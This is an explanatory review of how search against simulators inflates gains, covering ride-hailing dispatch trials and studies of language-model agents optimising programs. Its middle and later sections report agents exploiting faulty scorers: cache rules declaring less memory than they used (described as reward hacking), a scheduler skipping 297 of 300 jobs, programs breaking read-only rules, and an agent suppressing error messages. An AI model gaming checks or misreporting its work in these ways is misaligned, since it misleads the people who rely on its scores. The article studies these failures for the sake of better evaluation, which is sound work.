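$$p\,\big[w_1 \times \text{fare} + (1-w_1) \times \text{gain in location value} - w_2 \times \text{pickup distance}\big],$$

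where *p* is the probability that the trip will be completed and the three quantities in the brackets are on a common scale. Each weight changes steadily over the day, so its values at the start and end define it. That leaves four numbers to tune. The researchers chose them in DiDi's simulator with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier scores to decide which setting to try next.

In City I, drivers' total income rose by 4.28% in simulation and 1.98% in the live trial. In City II, it rose by 1.36% and 1.26%. The live gains were smaller, as the optimiser's curse would predict, but the simulated and deployed policies also differed. The simulated policy discarded matches that were likely to fail, using a threshold that adapted to recent results. DiDi's live system couldn't supply those results quickly enough, so the engineers left this feature out. The engineers also had to follow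 business rules that DiDi had tuned for the old dispatcher.

These constraints probably explain part of the shrinkage. In City I, the gain in completion rate fell from 3.57% to 0.26%, a much larger drop than the one in income, and the missing feature was meant to prevent cancellations. The search also tuned only four numbers, which limited how closely it could fit the quirks of particular days. City III, for which the paper reports no separate tuning, had a simulated income gain of 4.20%, nearly the same as City I's. This comparison gives no sign that tuning to one city's replay produced most of the gain, though it is weak evidence because the cities differ in other ways.

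The live test may also have understated the benefit. It alternated policies in three-hour periods, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues write that alternating policies usually underestimates long-term effects. After DiDi deployed the dispatcher fully in one city, they compared that city with others that still used the old method and estimated an improvement of about 5.3%. But this figure refers to an undisclosed mixture of measures, so it can't be compared with the income gains.

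Some deployments don't provide a simulated gain that can be compared with the live one. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in a simulator and then ran a 28-day live trial covering about 100,000 requests a day. Completions and driver income rose. During training, however, the policy's reward came from a learned model of which matches tend to go well. That reward ranks matches but doesn't correspond to trips or money, so we can't calculate what fraction of the training score carried over to the live trial.

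### Two simulators that disagree

DiDi's engineers check their simulators against real data. In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a simulator whose answer and completion figures were within 1.5% of the real ones. Their method, D2SN, increased simulated driver income by 0.7–3.9%, but the paper gives no live result.

When Liu and colleagues later ran D2SN in GenMatch's simulator, its GMV was 0.05% to 0.47% lower than the deployed dispatcher's in all three cities. The comparison with Yue and colleagues' results isn't exact, because they used Chinese cities, a different baseline and ten-minute stretches of traffic. Researchers also rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. Still, reproducing the old policy's results doesn't show that a simulator can predict the *difference* a new policy will make. The simulated junction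 had the same weakness after the engineers had matched its baseline delay to the street's.

### A freight railway that promises too early

Some transport companies can't run a live comparison. SBB Cargo, the freight arm of the Swiss national railways, moves single wagons across the country by passing them from one train to another. Moldenhauer, Germann and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-time Optimization of Transport Chains for Single Wagon Load Railway Transport* that, in early offline experiments, assigning each wagon to the first available route missed 7–12% of requests compared with the best possible plan. The company therefore built an optimiser that can make room for new wagons by rerouting those already booked.

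In operation, the booking system finds a route, promises the customer its arrival time and makes that time the wagon's deadline. Often only one route can still meet the deadline, so the optimiser has nothing to rearrange, and Moldenhauer and colleagues say that it then does no better than the simple method. The simulation omits this constraint, which the railway imposes on itself. Waiting slightly longer before making the promise, as parcel companies do, could recover some of the gain, but the railway would have to change several computer systems. That might not be worth the effort at present, because falling traffic has left more room on the trains. Moldenhauer and colleagues consider A/B testing impossible in production, so the gain in live use remains unknown.

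### Trials that nobody publishes

A company has little reason to publish a paper about a dispatcher that did well in simulation and failed in live trials. Published comparisons of simulated and live gains are therefore a selected sample, and they may understate how much gains usually shrink in live trials.

Suppose a company develops many policies, each with a simulated gain of 4%. Their measured live gains average 0.5% and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the company publishes only the policies with a measured live gain above 1%, it will publish about three in ten, with an average measured gain of 1.6%. Readers will conclude that 40% of a simulated gain survives in live trials, when the average across all the policies is about 12%. Some of the published policies will also have had lucky trials, so their measured live gains will overstate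 their true gains on average.

The real filter is evidently less strict, since DiDi's researchers published ProfiLLM's 0.47%. That result doesn't look like a lucky pilot either, because the gain was 0.36% after five days and rose as the test continued. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues even reported a loss. Besides Cities I and II, they ran live tests in three smaller cities, where driver income changed by +0.28%, −0.74% and +0.15%. The paper's headline gain of 1.3% gives more weight to cities with more dispatch requests, which is reasonable for a company interested in total income. The simple average of the five cities is 0.6%.

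## Do AI agents that search against a simulator show the same bias?

DiDi's search tuned only four weights. A language model that writes code can change the whole dispatcher, which gives it many more ways to earn a high score that the real system won't repeat. Experiments with such agents have found inflated scores and wrong choices. As in any other search, this happens mostly because someone keeps the candidate that scored best.

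### Propose, score, store, repeat

Computer scientists already use language models to write schedulers, load balancers and similar programs. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, call this "AI-driven research for systems". A person first supplies the problem, a simulator, some recorded workloads and a starting program. Then the loop begins:

1. A prompt generator collects the problem description, the simulator's code and a few earlier programs.
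2. A language model writes a new program or edits an old one.
3. An evaluator runs the program in the simulator and scores it.
4. A database stores the program and its score.
5. A selector picks stored programs to put in the next prompt.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or the researcher is satisfied, and the researcher reports the best program. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for searching against a simulator instead of the real system. The real system's code is often too long for the model to read at once, and a simulated test can be orders of magnitude faster. Each of their ten searches ran for a hundred rounds, took one to eight hours, and cost at most $30.

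Selection starts at step 5, before anyone picks a final winner. The selector favours programs that scored well, so the model's next proposals resemble earlier winners, including any that were lucky or benefited from a flaw in the simulator. The researcher selects again at the end, and a third time if they repeat the whole loop and keep the best run.

The database does not record all of the selection. A coding agent can test several versions in the simulator before it submits one, so each stored program may be the winner of a smaller search. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) gave a coding agent its own evaluation tool, and the agent made an average of 57 tool calls per submitted program, some of them evaluations. The limit on disappointment derived earlier grows with the number of candidates, so calculating it from the number of stored programs would understate it here.

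### Scores the agent could not see

One precaution is to withhold some of the data from the search. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the program decides when a computing job should use spare cloud machines, which are 60–90% cheaper than ordinary ones but can become unavailable at any time. The search used only 30% of the recorded histories of machine availability, and the researchers reported results on the full set. On average, the best policy saved 6% more than the best published one, and it saved up to 35% more on individual histories.

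The full set of histories presumably includes the 30% that guided the search. If tuning inflated the savings on those histories by two percentage points and didn't affect the rest, the reported average would be only 0.6 points too high. But the 35% figure is the largest of many results, so it is a poor guide to what a new user should expect.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) enforced the separation more strictly in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. They asked five language models to improve the prompts, tools and control code around another model. The search works the same way, although this isn't a physical simulation. Each agent saw detailed results on one set of cases and only an average score on a second. It could not see a third set, which a separate server used to score the final submission.

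In most of the 111 runs, the submitted version scored lower on the hidden cases than the best score the agent had seen on the second set. The optimiser's curse predicts this drop even for searches as short as these, with a median of only eight evaluations requested per run. Ursekar and colleagues point out that the hidden cases may simply have been harder. Scoring the untuned starting version on both sets would help settle this, just as the baseline plan's gap revealed the junction simulator's general optimism.

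### Choosing a genetic circuit

Held-out cases can't reveal an error that a simulator makes in the same way on every case. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measures this kind of error exactly, using a problem small enough to score every design. The problem is choosing gates for a genetic circuit, in which genes that switch each other on and off let a cell perform simple logic. A checker can confirm that a circuit computes the right function, but it gives every valid choice of gates the same mark, so ranking them requires a simulator.

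Flynn's simplified simulator predicts the circuit's steady output and gives higher scores to wider gaps between its "on" and "off" levels. The reference simulators use the same published gate measurements but score other properties. Two measure, in slightly different ways, how cleanly "on" and "off" separate once variation between individual cells is included. A third predicts how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and a fourth predicts how quickly the circuit responds.

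If *d*_cheap is the design that the cheap simulator ranks first, its *fidelity regret* is

$$\text{Reg} = \max_{d} s_{\text{ref}}(d) - s_{\text{ref}}(d_{\text{cheap}}),$$

the reference score lost by trusting the cheap simulator. This is ordinary regret, with a reference simulator in place of reality. Flynn divides it by the range of reference scores, so zero means the best design available and one means the worst.

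The 21,362 designs covered every way to choose three or four gates from five gate libraries, in two layouts for each size. The libraries come from *E. coli*, yeast and a gut bacterium. Flynn calculated regret for 72 combinations of library, layout and reference. Regret averaged 0.369, compared with about 0.54 for a valid design picked at random, and was zero in only six combinations.

| Reference property | Median regret | Share of designs that the cheap simulator's choice beats (median) |
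|---|---|---|
| Quality of on/off signal | 0.195 | 93% |
| Separation of on and off | 0.241 | 94% |
| Growth burden | 0.467 | 55% |

The simplified simulator is a reasonable guide to signal quality but hardly better than chance for growth. It doesn't model the load a circuit puts on the cell, so a search can pick gates that slow growth without any penalty. In the yeast library, average regret was 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth burden.

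Some of this regret reflects a difference in goals more than an error. The simplified simulator wasn't meant to predict growth, and a biologist who needs a strong signal might accept slower cells. The experiment shows how often and how badly choices made with the simplified simulator go wrong, but not how much the winner's score was inflated, because signal strength and growth have different units.

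The reference is also a simulator. It combines laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody built the complete circuits to check it. The exact figures also depend on a simplification, because Flynn placed each set of gates in one fixed order. When Flynn allowed every order, the regret in the worst case fell from 0.999 to 0.123. Flynn recalculated eight cases this way, and regret rose in three and fell in five but stayed above zero in all of them.

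### More search, more regret

Those figures are for the design that the simplified simulator scores highest, which a search might never find. Flynn therefore had three of Anthropic's Claude models propose circuits. Their weights were frozen, so the models could respond to scores in their prompts but did not learn from them permanently.

In *best-of-n*, the model proposes several designs without seeing any scores, and the program keeps the one that the cheap simulator likes most. In *iterative refinement*, the model sees the cheap score after each round and tries to improve its design. *Evolutionary search* also returns the scores, over several generations of designs. These are the average regrets, pooled across models:

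| Round or generation | Iterative refinement | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.718 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 0.742 | Not run |

More than half of the rise under refinement came in the second round. The figures are imprecise because each point is based on nine or ten runs. The 95% interval is 0.485 to 0.718 in the first round and 0.647 to 0.836 in the fifth.

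Regret showed no such rise with best-of-n. As the number of proposals grew, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and barely changed for the larger Opus 4.5, from 0.880 to 0.885. Flynn observes that regret increased only when the model received the simulator's score as feedback.

That doesn't make best-of-n safer. For both models, it ended with more regret on average than refinement did. It also still picks its winner by the simplified simulator's score, and Opus's regret seems to have levelled off at that of the design that the simplified simulator scores highest, which left little room for an increase. The comparison shows that feedback can steer a model towards bad designs, but it is weak evidence that withholding feedback would protect against choosing them.

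Opus also searched better than Haiku. In 44 matched comparisons at the highest search effort, Opus found the circuit that the simplified simulator ranked highest in 86.4% of runs, and Haiku did so in 60.0%. Opus's scores on that simulator were higher by 0.060, but its regret was also higher, by 0.053, meaning it chose slightly worse circuits. A plausible explanation is that a more capable model reaches the top of the simulator's ranking more often, even when the circuits there are poor. However, the 95% interval for the difference in regret only just excludes zero (0.001 to 0.105), and Flynn did not correct for multiple comparisons. Flynn set aside the third model, Sonnet 4.5, because about 80% of its answers hit the length limit before they were complete.

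Conventional search algorithms can also go wrong in this way. Flynn ran two, one based on reinforcement learning and one on evolution, and scored their designs for growth burden. Depending on the setting, their average regret ranged from 79% to 325% of the regret of the simplified simulator's top-scoring design. It can exceed 100% because a search that stops near that design may stop at one that slows growth even more.

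### The same proposals, judged twice

Long searches might simply produce strange designs that would do badly on any second test. To rule this out, Flynn scored the same proposals for one yeast circuit layout, chosen by the same low-compute score, against two references.

| Search effort | Regret for growth burden | Regret for on/off separation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.558 | 0.313 |
| Second | 0.575 | 0.291 |
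| Third | 0.623 | 0.248 |
| Fourth | 0.628 | 0.233 |
| Highest | 0.674 | 0.199 |
| Cheap simulator's favourite | 0.771 | 0.000 |

More search made the circuits worse for growth and better for separation. The last row shows that, in both columns, each extra round brought the proposals closer to the simplified simulator's top-ranked design. By the reference, that design is the best of all for separation but one of the worse ones for growth. The effect of more search therefore depended on whether the simplified simulator's top-ranked design was also good by the reference.

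This control doesn't quite isolate error in the simulator from a difference in objectives, although Flynn says it does, because growth and separation are different properties and the simplified simulator models only one of them. It does rule out the idea that optimisation pressure is harmful in itself. It also suggests spending some of the budget on scoring the leading designs with the reference, which worked well in Flynn's later tests.

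### Caches that used more memory than they reported

An agent's program may also interfere with the scoring. Dwivedula and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write rules for what to remove from a cache (a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data) when it is full. The baseline rule, FIFO, removes whatever arrived first.

The cache simulator relies on each rule to declare how much memory it uses for metadata on each stored object. The language model's rules declared 16 bytes per object but used as many as 40. The simulator therefore undercounted the memory in use and admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which increased the number of requests it could serve. The advantage is larger for small objects. When 24 bytes per object go uncounted, a cache can hold about 21% more 100-byte objects, but only 0.6% more 4,000-byte objects.

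After fifty rounds, the rules appeared to beat FIFO by 3% to 5.1%. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of this to the false memory reports but don't say how much. After they corrected the reports by hand, the best rule still beat FIFO, by 1.2% to 13.66%. The two ranges may come from different recordings of cache traffic, in which case the difference between them wouldn't show the effect of the false reports. The search had found a useful rule, but the original comparison with FIFO was unfair.

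Selection may have had little to do with the false reports. According to the paper's appendix, all fifty rules under-reported their memory, although the main text says only that several did. If every candidate had the same flaw, it would not have decided which one won, but it would still have inflated the winner's gain over FIFO, which reported its memory correctly. The junction's missing lorries, by contrast, were harmless because they affected the baseline too.

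A more capable coding agent, also running Opus 4.5, reported its memory accurately but broke other rules. Some of its programs overwrote data they were only allowed to read. One had a bug that frees the same memory twice, which can crash a program, and the tests missed it because they never ran that part of the code. The paper's main text and appendix disagree about how much these programs improved on FIFO, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but closing the memory-reporting loophole did not make the scores trustworthy.

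### A scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 jobs

The most extreme example comes from *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which compared three search strategies, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, all using the language model GPT-5-mini. Researchers in this field often run a strategy one to three times and report the best program. Oved and colleagues ran each strategy forty times on each of five tasks, with two hundred rounds per run.

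The best score rises with the number of runs, a point for which Oved and colleagues cite Smith and Winkler, but not all of the rise is an illusion. Two of the tasks have no randomness, so a higher score on them is a real improvement, at least in the simulator. On a task about moving data cheaply between clouds, EvoX ranked last of the three strategies on the average single run and first when each strategy kept its best of forty. Comparing one strategy's best of forty with another's only run would be misleading, even though luck in the evaluation affects neither score.

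The problem arose in a task about scheduling database transactions. Each program has to order three batches of 100 transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator checks that no transaction appears twice, but not that all of them appear.

| Strategy | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 255 |
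| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's winning program schedules one transaction from each batch and ignores the other 99. Only two of its forty runs produced such a program, but keeping the best of the forty guarantees that one of them is reported. A study with one run would have had a 5% chance of encountering the flaw, and one with three runs about 15%.

The flaw distorts the average as well as the maximum. AdaEvolve's 40 runs average 4,766, the highest of the three strategies. If both faulty programs scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs average about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last, behind EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229).

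Cheng and colleagues, whose project this benchmark came from, had argued that performance problems suit AI search because correctness is easy to check. Their example was checking that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The benchmark's evaluator didn't make this check, although it would have been easy. The team's own average scores on the transaction task, between about 3,600 and 4,240, are lower than what EvoX achieved with the full workload, so nothing suggests that those scores depended on the flaw.

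### Traffic plans chosen from seven trials

Transport agents search in the same way, usually with far fewer trials. In *SimTIO*, Li and Ke (2026) built a system that proposes changes to a road network and tests them in SUMO, the traffic simulator that served as the reference in the signal experiments. The system finds the ten worst bottlenecks, then tries three random changes, such as new signal timings, lower speed limits or different routes for some drivers. Language models use the simulated results to choose up to two refinements from a permitted list, and the program then tests up to two combinations. It keeps the best of these trials, of which there are up to seven, or leaves the roads unchanged if none is good enough.

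A plan counts as an improvement if it cuts delay at the bottlenecks by at least 1% without causing too much trouble elsewhere. Li and Ke tested the system on five American road networks, with three sets of simulated trips for each. They compared it with random search and with a fixed rule that targets the worst bottleneck, giving all three methods the same number of simulations.

| | Language models | Random search | Fixed rule |
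|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an improving plan | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| Average cut in bottleneck delay | 9.18% | 9.00% | 9.60% |
| Average cut in delay across the network | 2.78% | 3.03% | 2.69% |

The language models led random search by two cases. The differences in bottleneck delay could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.407 against random search and 0.639 against the fixed rule), and the fixed rule did slightly better on that measure. Li and Ke claim only that their system finds acceptable plans more often and is otherwise competitive.

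None of the three methods was tested outside the simulator, or even on different simulated traffic. Each plan was chosen and scored on the same 2,400 trips. Suppose all seven plans had no real effect, and the particular trips changed each plan's bottleneck delay by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 3%. The best of the seven would then appear to cut delay by about 4%, and it would pass the 1% threshold 96% of the time. The limits on delay elsewhere would reject some of these lucky plans, and using the same trips for every plan reduces the noise. Luck alone is also an unlikely explanation for the Manhattan network, where bottleneck delay fell by 21% and delay across the network by 11%. Running each winning plan on the other two sets of trips would have been an easy way to check whether its gains were due to luck.

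The simulated traffic may also be unrealistic. Li and Ke generated the trips artificially and did not match them to traffic counts. The simulated drivers also keep their usual routes unless a plan reroutes them, whereas in a real city some would change their route once a junction became faster. The system does guard against the kind of flaw that ruined the transaction task, because it discards any plan that removes trips or changes where they start or end.

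### Shared scooters and a suspicious minimum green

In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that teaches itself to use SUMO. In about 80 hours of practice it wrote 150 reusable procedures, which it can look up when it gets a new task. In one test, it had to decide how to redistribute shared electric scooters between docking stations by comparing doing nothing, sending trucks on a schedule, and paying riders to leave scooters where they are needed. It had no procedures for shared scooters, so it adapted those for road networks, cycle lanes and freight deliveries.

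Another language model, Claude Opus 5, then reran the simulations and accepted the answer. This checked whether the agent had done the task properly, but only within SUMO, and nobody compared the result with a real scooter system. The judge also wasn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5 was the main model behind the agent's practice sessions and probably wrote many of the procedures. However, the comparison involved only three policies, all specified by the task, so there was much less selection than in a search over hundreds of programs.

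In one practice session, the agent built a signal controller that predicts arriving traffic and tested it with a minimum green time of eight seconds. A second agent, assigned to criticise the work, rejected the result because the controller usually switched as soon as the minimum allowed, so its score depended more on the arbitrary eight seconds than on the value of prediction. This resembles the junction simulator in which the shortest permitted cycle always won. The agent then tried a range of plausible settings, and the new tests did not establish that prediction helped.

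The agent can also be wrong about what the simulator leaves out. In a session on shared bicycles, it concluded three times that SUMO lacked a necessary feature, and the critic disproved each conclusion. In one case, the test had failed because of invalid routes, and the agent had suppressed the error messages that would have shown this.

Neither Liu and colleagues' agent nor SimTIO has had a live trial like ProfiLLM's.

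### Selection bias and deliberate exploitation

Selecting the program with the highest score can produce a meaningless result that looks like cheating, even if the agent had no intent to cheat. Suppose an agent writes programs and, by mistake, one in a thousand has a bug that makes it skip most of its work. If the scorer rewards skipped work, a search over several thousand programs will probably end with one of these, even if the agent doesn't know about the flaw. Exploitation is deliberate only if the agent recognises that the scorer is wrong and uses the error anyway.

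Flynn's experiment shows selection under a simulator that omits something important. The simulator scores contain no random noise, so luck can't explain the regret, and the models raised those scores because that was their task in the search. The optimistic validation scores in *HarnessOpt-Bench* are consistent with ordinary selection on noise, but harder hidden cases would produce the same pattern. Li and Ke's method is open to selection bias, but they did not measure it. The scooter task demonstrates neither problem.

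The caching and transaction studies go further and show programs exploiting a faulty scorer. Dwivedula and colleagues call the false memory reports "reward hacking", the usual term for earning a high score without doing the intended task. The term describes the result and doesn't establish a motive. A model could easily omit the update to a memory figure by mistake, and the same error might have spread to fifty rules because each prompt included earlier programs. A scheduler that handles one transaction in a hundred looks more suspicious, but Oved and colleagues don't report whether the model understood what the program did. Two such programs in forty runs could be either deliberate tricks or bugs that the search happened to reward.

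The difference matters when someone repairs the scorer. If the cause was a rare bug, adding the missing check removes the advantage, and the scorer goes back to rewarding real schedules. But an agent that looks for flaws on purpose may find another one. Researchers could test for deliberate flaw-seeking by telling the agent about the missing check, reminding it that every transaction has to run, and leaving the scorer unchanged.

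## Can AI agents tell when a simulator's omissions matter?

An agent can notice that a simulator leaves something out without knowing whether the omission changes the best choice. Leaving lorries out of the junction simulator didn't change which plan scored best, but leaving out the time lost at each change of the lights did. An engineer who treats both omissions the same way will either reject a good plan or install a bad one.

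Call the simulator's favourite plan *a* and a rival *b*. Their simulated delays are $\hat d_a$ and $\hat d_b$, and the omission hides a further $e_a$ and $e_b$ seconds. Plan *a* really is better if $\hat d_a + e_a < \hat d_b + e_b$, which rearranges to

$$e_a - e_b < \hat d_b - \hat d_a.$$

The plan ranked first in the simulator stays ahead if the extra delay the simulator omits for it is smaller than its lead. Someone who has spotted the omission still has to estimate how much delay is missing for these particular plans and this traffic to judge whether it matters.

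### Twenty-nine pairs

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a simulator's omissions matter. Its problems concern LLM serving, which means running a language model on many processors (GPUs) for many users at once. Each problem describes a system and a workload, and the model being tested has to pick which of four designs has the shortest 95th-percentile delay. This is the time within which 95% of requests finish or, in some problems, get their first word.

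The researchers treated an existing simulator as the reference and made seven faulty copies, changing one calculation in each. A token is a short unit of text that language models read and write.

| Decision | Fault in the simulator | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine takes a request | Counts reuse of earlier work only up to 512 tokens | 6 |
| Which machine takes a request | Counts reuse only in blocks of 256 tokens | 6 |
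| Which GPU writes the reply | Ignores competition for a shared network connection | 6 |
| How much of a prompt to process per step | Skips part of an interpolation between measured costs | 5 |
| How much of a prompt to process per step | Charges for the largest request instead of the sum | 2 |
| How much of a prompt to process per step | Swaps two coordinates when looking up a cost | 2 |
| How much of a prompt to process per step | Makes an arithmetic error in the interpolation | 2 |

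For each fault, they found pairs of workloads for which the faulty copy recommends the same design. The reference simulator recommends that design for one workload, so the recommendation is *upheld*, and a different design for the other, so the recommendation is *overturned*. The fault changes the predictions for both workloads. A model that always follows the recommendation, or always rejects it, can solve at most one problem in each pair.

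Thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models tried all 58 problems three times. They could read the system's specification, the designs' code, and the faulty simulator's code and output, but they couldn't run anything, and nobody told them about the fault. If *U* and *O* are the percentages of upheld and overturned problems that a model gets right, its scores are

$$\text{judgment} = \frac{U+O}{2}, \qquad \text{disposition} = \frac{U-O}{2}.$$

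A model that always follows the recommendation has a judgment of 50 and a disposition of +50. A negative disposition means the model is better at replacing bad recommendations than at keeping good ones.

### One shared connection

One pair involves the network fault. One GPU processes the user's prompt, and either the same GPU or another one generates the reply. Moving the job to another GPU means sending stored results over the network. In the specification, each GPU has a single network connection, so transfers that leave it at the same time slow each other down. The faulty simulator gives every pair of GPUs its own link.

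The recommended design sends each reply to the GPU with the fewest current and incoming jobs, which spreads the transfers widely. Its closest rival never moves a job. The other two designs are slower in both simulators.

| Delay in seconds | Smaller transfers | Larger transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the jobs, faulty simulator | 2.826 | 1.649 |
| Never move, both simulators | 3.465 | 1.816 |
| Lead of the recommended design | 0.639 | 0.167 |
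| Delay hidden by the fault | 0.204 | 0.407 |
| Spread the jobs, reference simulator | 3.030 | 2.056 |

When transfers are smaller, the lead is three times the hidden delay, so the recommendation still holds. When transfers are about twice as large, the hidden delay is more than twice the lead, so never moving a job is better.

GPT-6.1 Sol found the fault in the first workload, estimated a corrected delay of about 3.03 seconds and kept the recommended design. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the fault in both workloads. For the larger transfers, it estimated a corrected delay of 2.02 seconds and correctly switched designs. For the smaller transfers, it cited "severe contention" without estimating its size and switched to the slower design.

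This pair was easier than most. Across all models, agents kept the valid recommendation in 37 of 39 attempts and replaced the invalid one in 29 of 39. But they also chose correctly for the larger transfers in 26 of 39 attempts without any simulator files, so some of the right answers may reflect a general preference for not moving jobs.

### Two models far ahead

These are the models' final choices, after a review turn described below. Each model made 87 attempts at pairs.

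| Model | Upheld, % right | Overturned, % right | Judgment | Disposition | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95 | 30 | 63 | +33 | 25 |
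| GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 23 | 60 | +37 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 18 | 59 | +40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 22 | 52 | +30 | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 6 | 51 | +45 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 | 0 |
| *Always follow* | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 | 0 |

With no simulator, the thirteen models scored between 20 and 37 on judgment, and random guessing would score 25. With the reference simulator, twelve of them scored at least 97 and Grok 4.7 scored 90. The faults therefore lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 5 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 14. Most of the others ended up closer to the rule of always following the recommendation.

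GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5 have almost the same judgment for different reasons. Grok 4.5 rarely departs from the recommendation. GPT-5.6 Terra departs from it fairly often, but it drops good recommendations nearly as often as it corrects bad ones.

### Finding the fault and still choosing wrongly

A separate language model recorded whether each response named the fault. The published counts add up to 1,238 responses that did, of which 319 (about a quarter) still chose the wrong design. In 190 of those, the tested model kept a recommendation that the fault had invalidated. In 102 it abandoned a valid one, and in the remaining 27 it replaced an invalid recommendation with another wrong design. When the two best models erred after naming the fault, they mostly overreacted, abandoning a valid recommendation in 25 of 29 cases.

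The same model can make the right choice on one attempt at a problem and the wrong choice on another. GPT-5.6 Terra twice noticed that the simulator was undercounting reused work in a routing problem. Once it compared the records of two designs and kept the right one. The other time it considered only the lost reuse and switched designs, although the one it abandoned was 75% better in the reference simulator.

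Hwang and colleagues also told three models to check the simulator's code against the specification before choosing. GPT-5.6 Sol named the fault in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It solved more overturned problems (59, up from 34) but fewer upheld ones (60, down from 76), so its judgment rose by only five points. GPT-5.6 Luna also named the fault more often, but its judgment fell slightly. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already reading the code, barely changed. The instruction implies that something is wrong, which may have made the models too quick to treat the simulator as faulty. Grok 4.7 did this even without the instruction. All 18 of its errors with the reference simulator came from doubting sound cost measurements and switching away from the right design.

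Seeing the simulator's output can make an agent do worse. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48% of overturned problems when it had the simulator's code and settings but none of its results. When the researchers added the detailed records of each simulated run, it solved only 10%, because it much more often chose the option that the faulty simulator ranked highest. When they added the predictions as well, it solved 39%.

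### What the review repaired and broke

After its first choice, each model had to review that choice and name any limitation it considered important. It received no new evidence but could open files it had skipped.

Across the thirteen models, the review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors. Of the corrections, 142 replaced an invalid recommendation, while 46 of the new errors replaced a valid one. GPT-5.6 Sol gained most, with 31 corrections and 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and 15 new errors, which raised its judgment by only one point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had initially rejected too many valid recommendations. Between them, they restored 27 valid recommendations and lost two.

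Some of the improvement probably came from reading more of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the faulty part in 4% of its first turns, but by the end it had done so in 80% of conversations. The experiment has no comparison in which models get the same extra time without being asked to doubt their answer, so it can't show how much the request itself contributed.

### How far the scores carry over

SIRIS contains equal numbers of upheld problems, where the simulator's recommendation remains valid despite the fault, and overturned problems, where it does not. Real work may have a different mix. If faults rarely change the best choice, always following the simulator is hard to beat. GPT-6 Astra got 7 of 87 upheld attempts wrong and 86 of 87 overturned ones right, so it does better than always following the simulator only if the fault changes the best choice in more than 7/(7 + 86), or about 8%, of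 cases. The threshold is 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These thresholds treat both kinds of error as equally bad. But among responses that named the fault, from the eight models with measured losses, keeping an invalid recommendation typically caused more extra delay (a median of 24%) than abandoning a valid one (14%).

The problems all come from one field and one family of simulators, each contains one fault, and the correct answers come from a reference simulator rather than real hardware. The models also had a correct specification of the system, so they could find the fault by comparing the code with the specification. If a city's simulator leaves out pedestrians, the specification may well leave them out too.

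Each problem had four designs fixed in advance, and nobody had searched for designs that benefit from the fault. An agent that searches against a simulator tends to end up with such designs, which makes the fault more likely to matter. Hwang and colleagues suggest testing whether a language model's review would improve such a search, but they have not done so.

### Changing an assumption and running it again

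The models in that experiment had to estimate a fault's effect by reading. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) introduces MechSim, a system whose agents can change an assumption and rerun the simulator. The agents first list the simulator's assumptions and map which variables affect which. For example, if an epidemic simulator predicts that closing schools will reduce infections, the agents can alter the assumed contact between children and measure how much the prediction changes.

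In the COVID-19 test, agents used six simple epidemic simulators to rank nine policies, and a more detailed simulator supplied the correct ranking. One policy reduces transmission but sends a larger share of severe cases to hospital, which the simplest simulator can't represent because it has no hospitals. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, 82% of MechSim's top three policies were among those the detailed simulator preferred. The best of three other reasoning methods reached 71% using the same simulation results. Judging from the published scores, about five of the nine policies counted as preferred, so a random list would get about 56%. In a similar test on measles, MechSim's top three scored 61%, below a rival's 72%.

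These scores don't separate harmful assumptions from harmless ones, so readers can't tell from them whether MechSim also abandons good recommendations. Readers also can't tell whether rerunning the simulator caused the improvement, because MechSim also searches the scientific literature and checks its own explanations. The experiment that removed components one at a time doesn't resolve this, because it measured the quality of explanations, not of decisions.

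### When the agent writes the model

Agents that build the optimisation model themselves can leave things out of it. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vehicle routing, where a language model reads a description of a delivery problem and writes a program to find the cheapest routes that obey the problem's rules. The usual test is whether the program finds the same lowest cost as a correct program.

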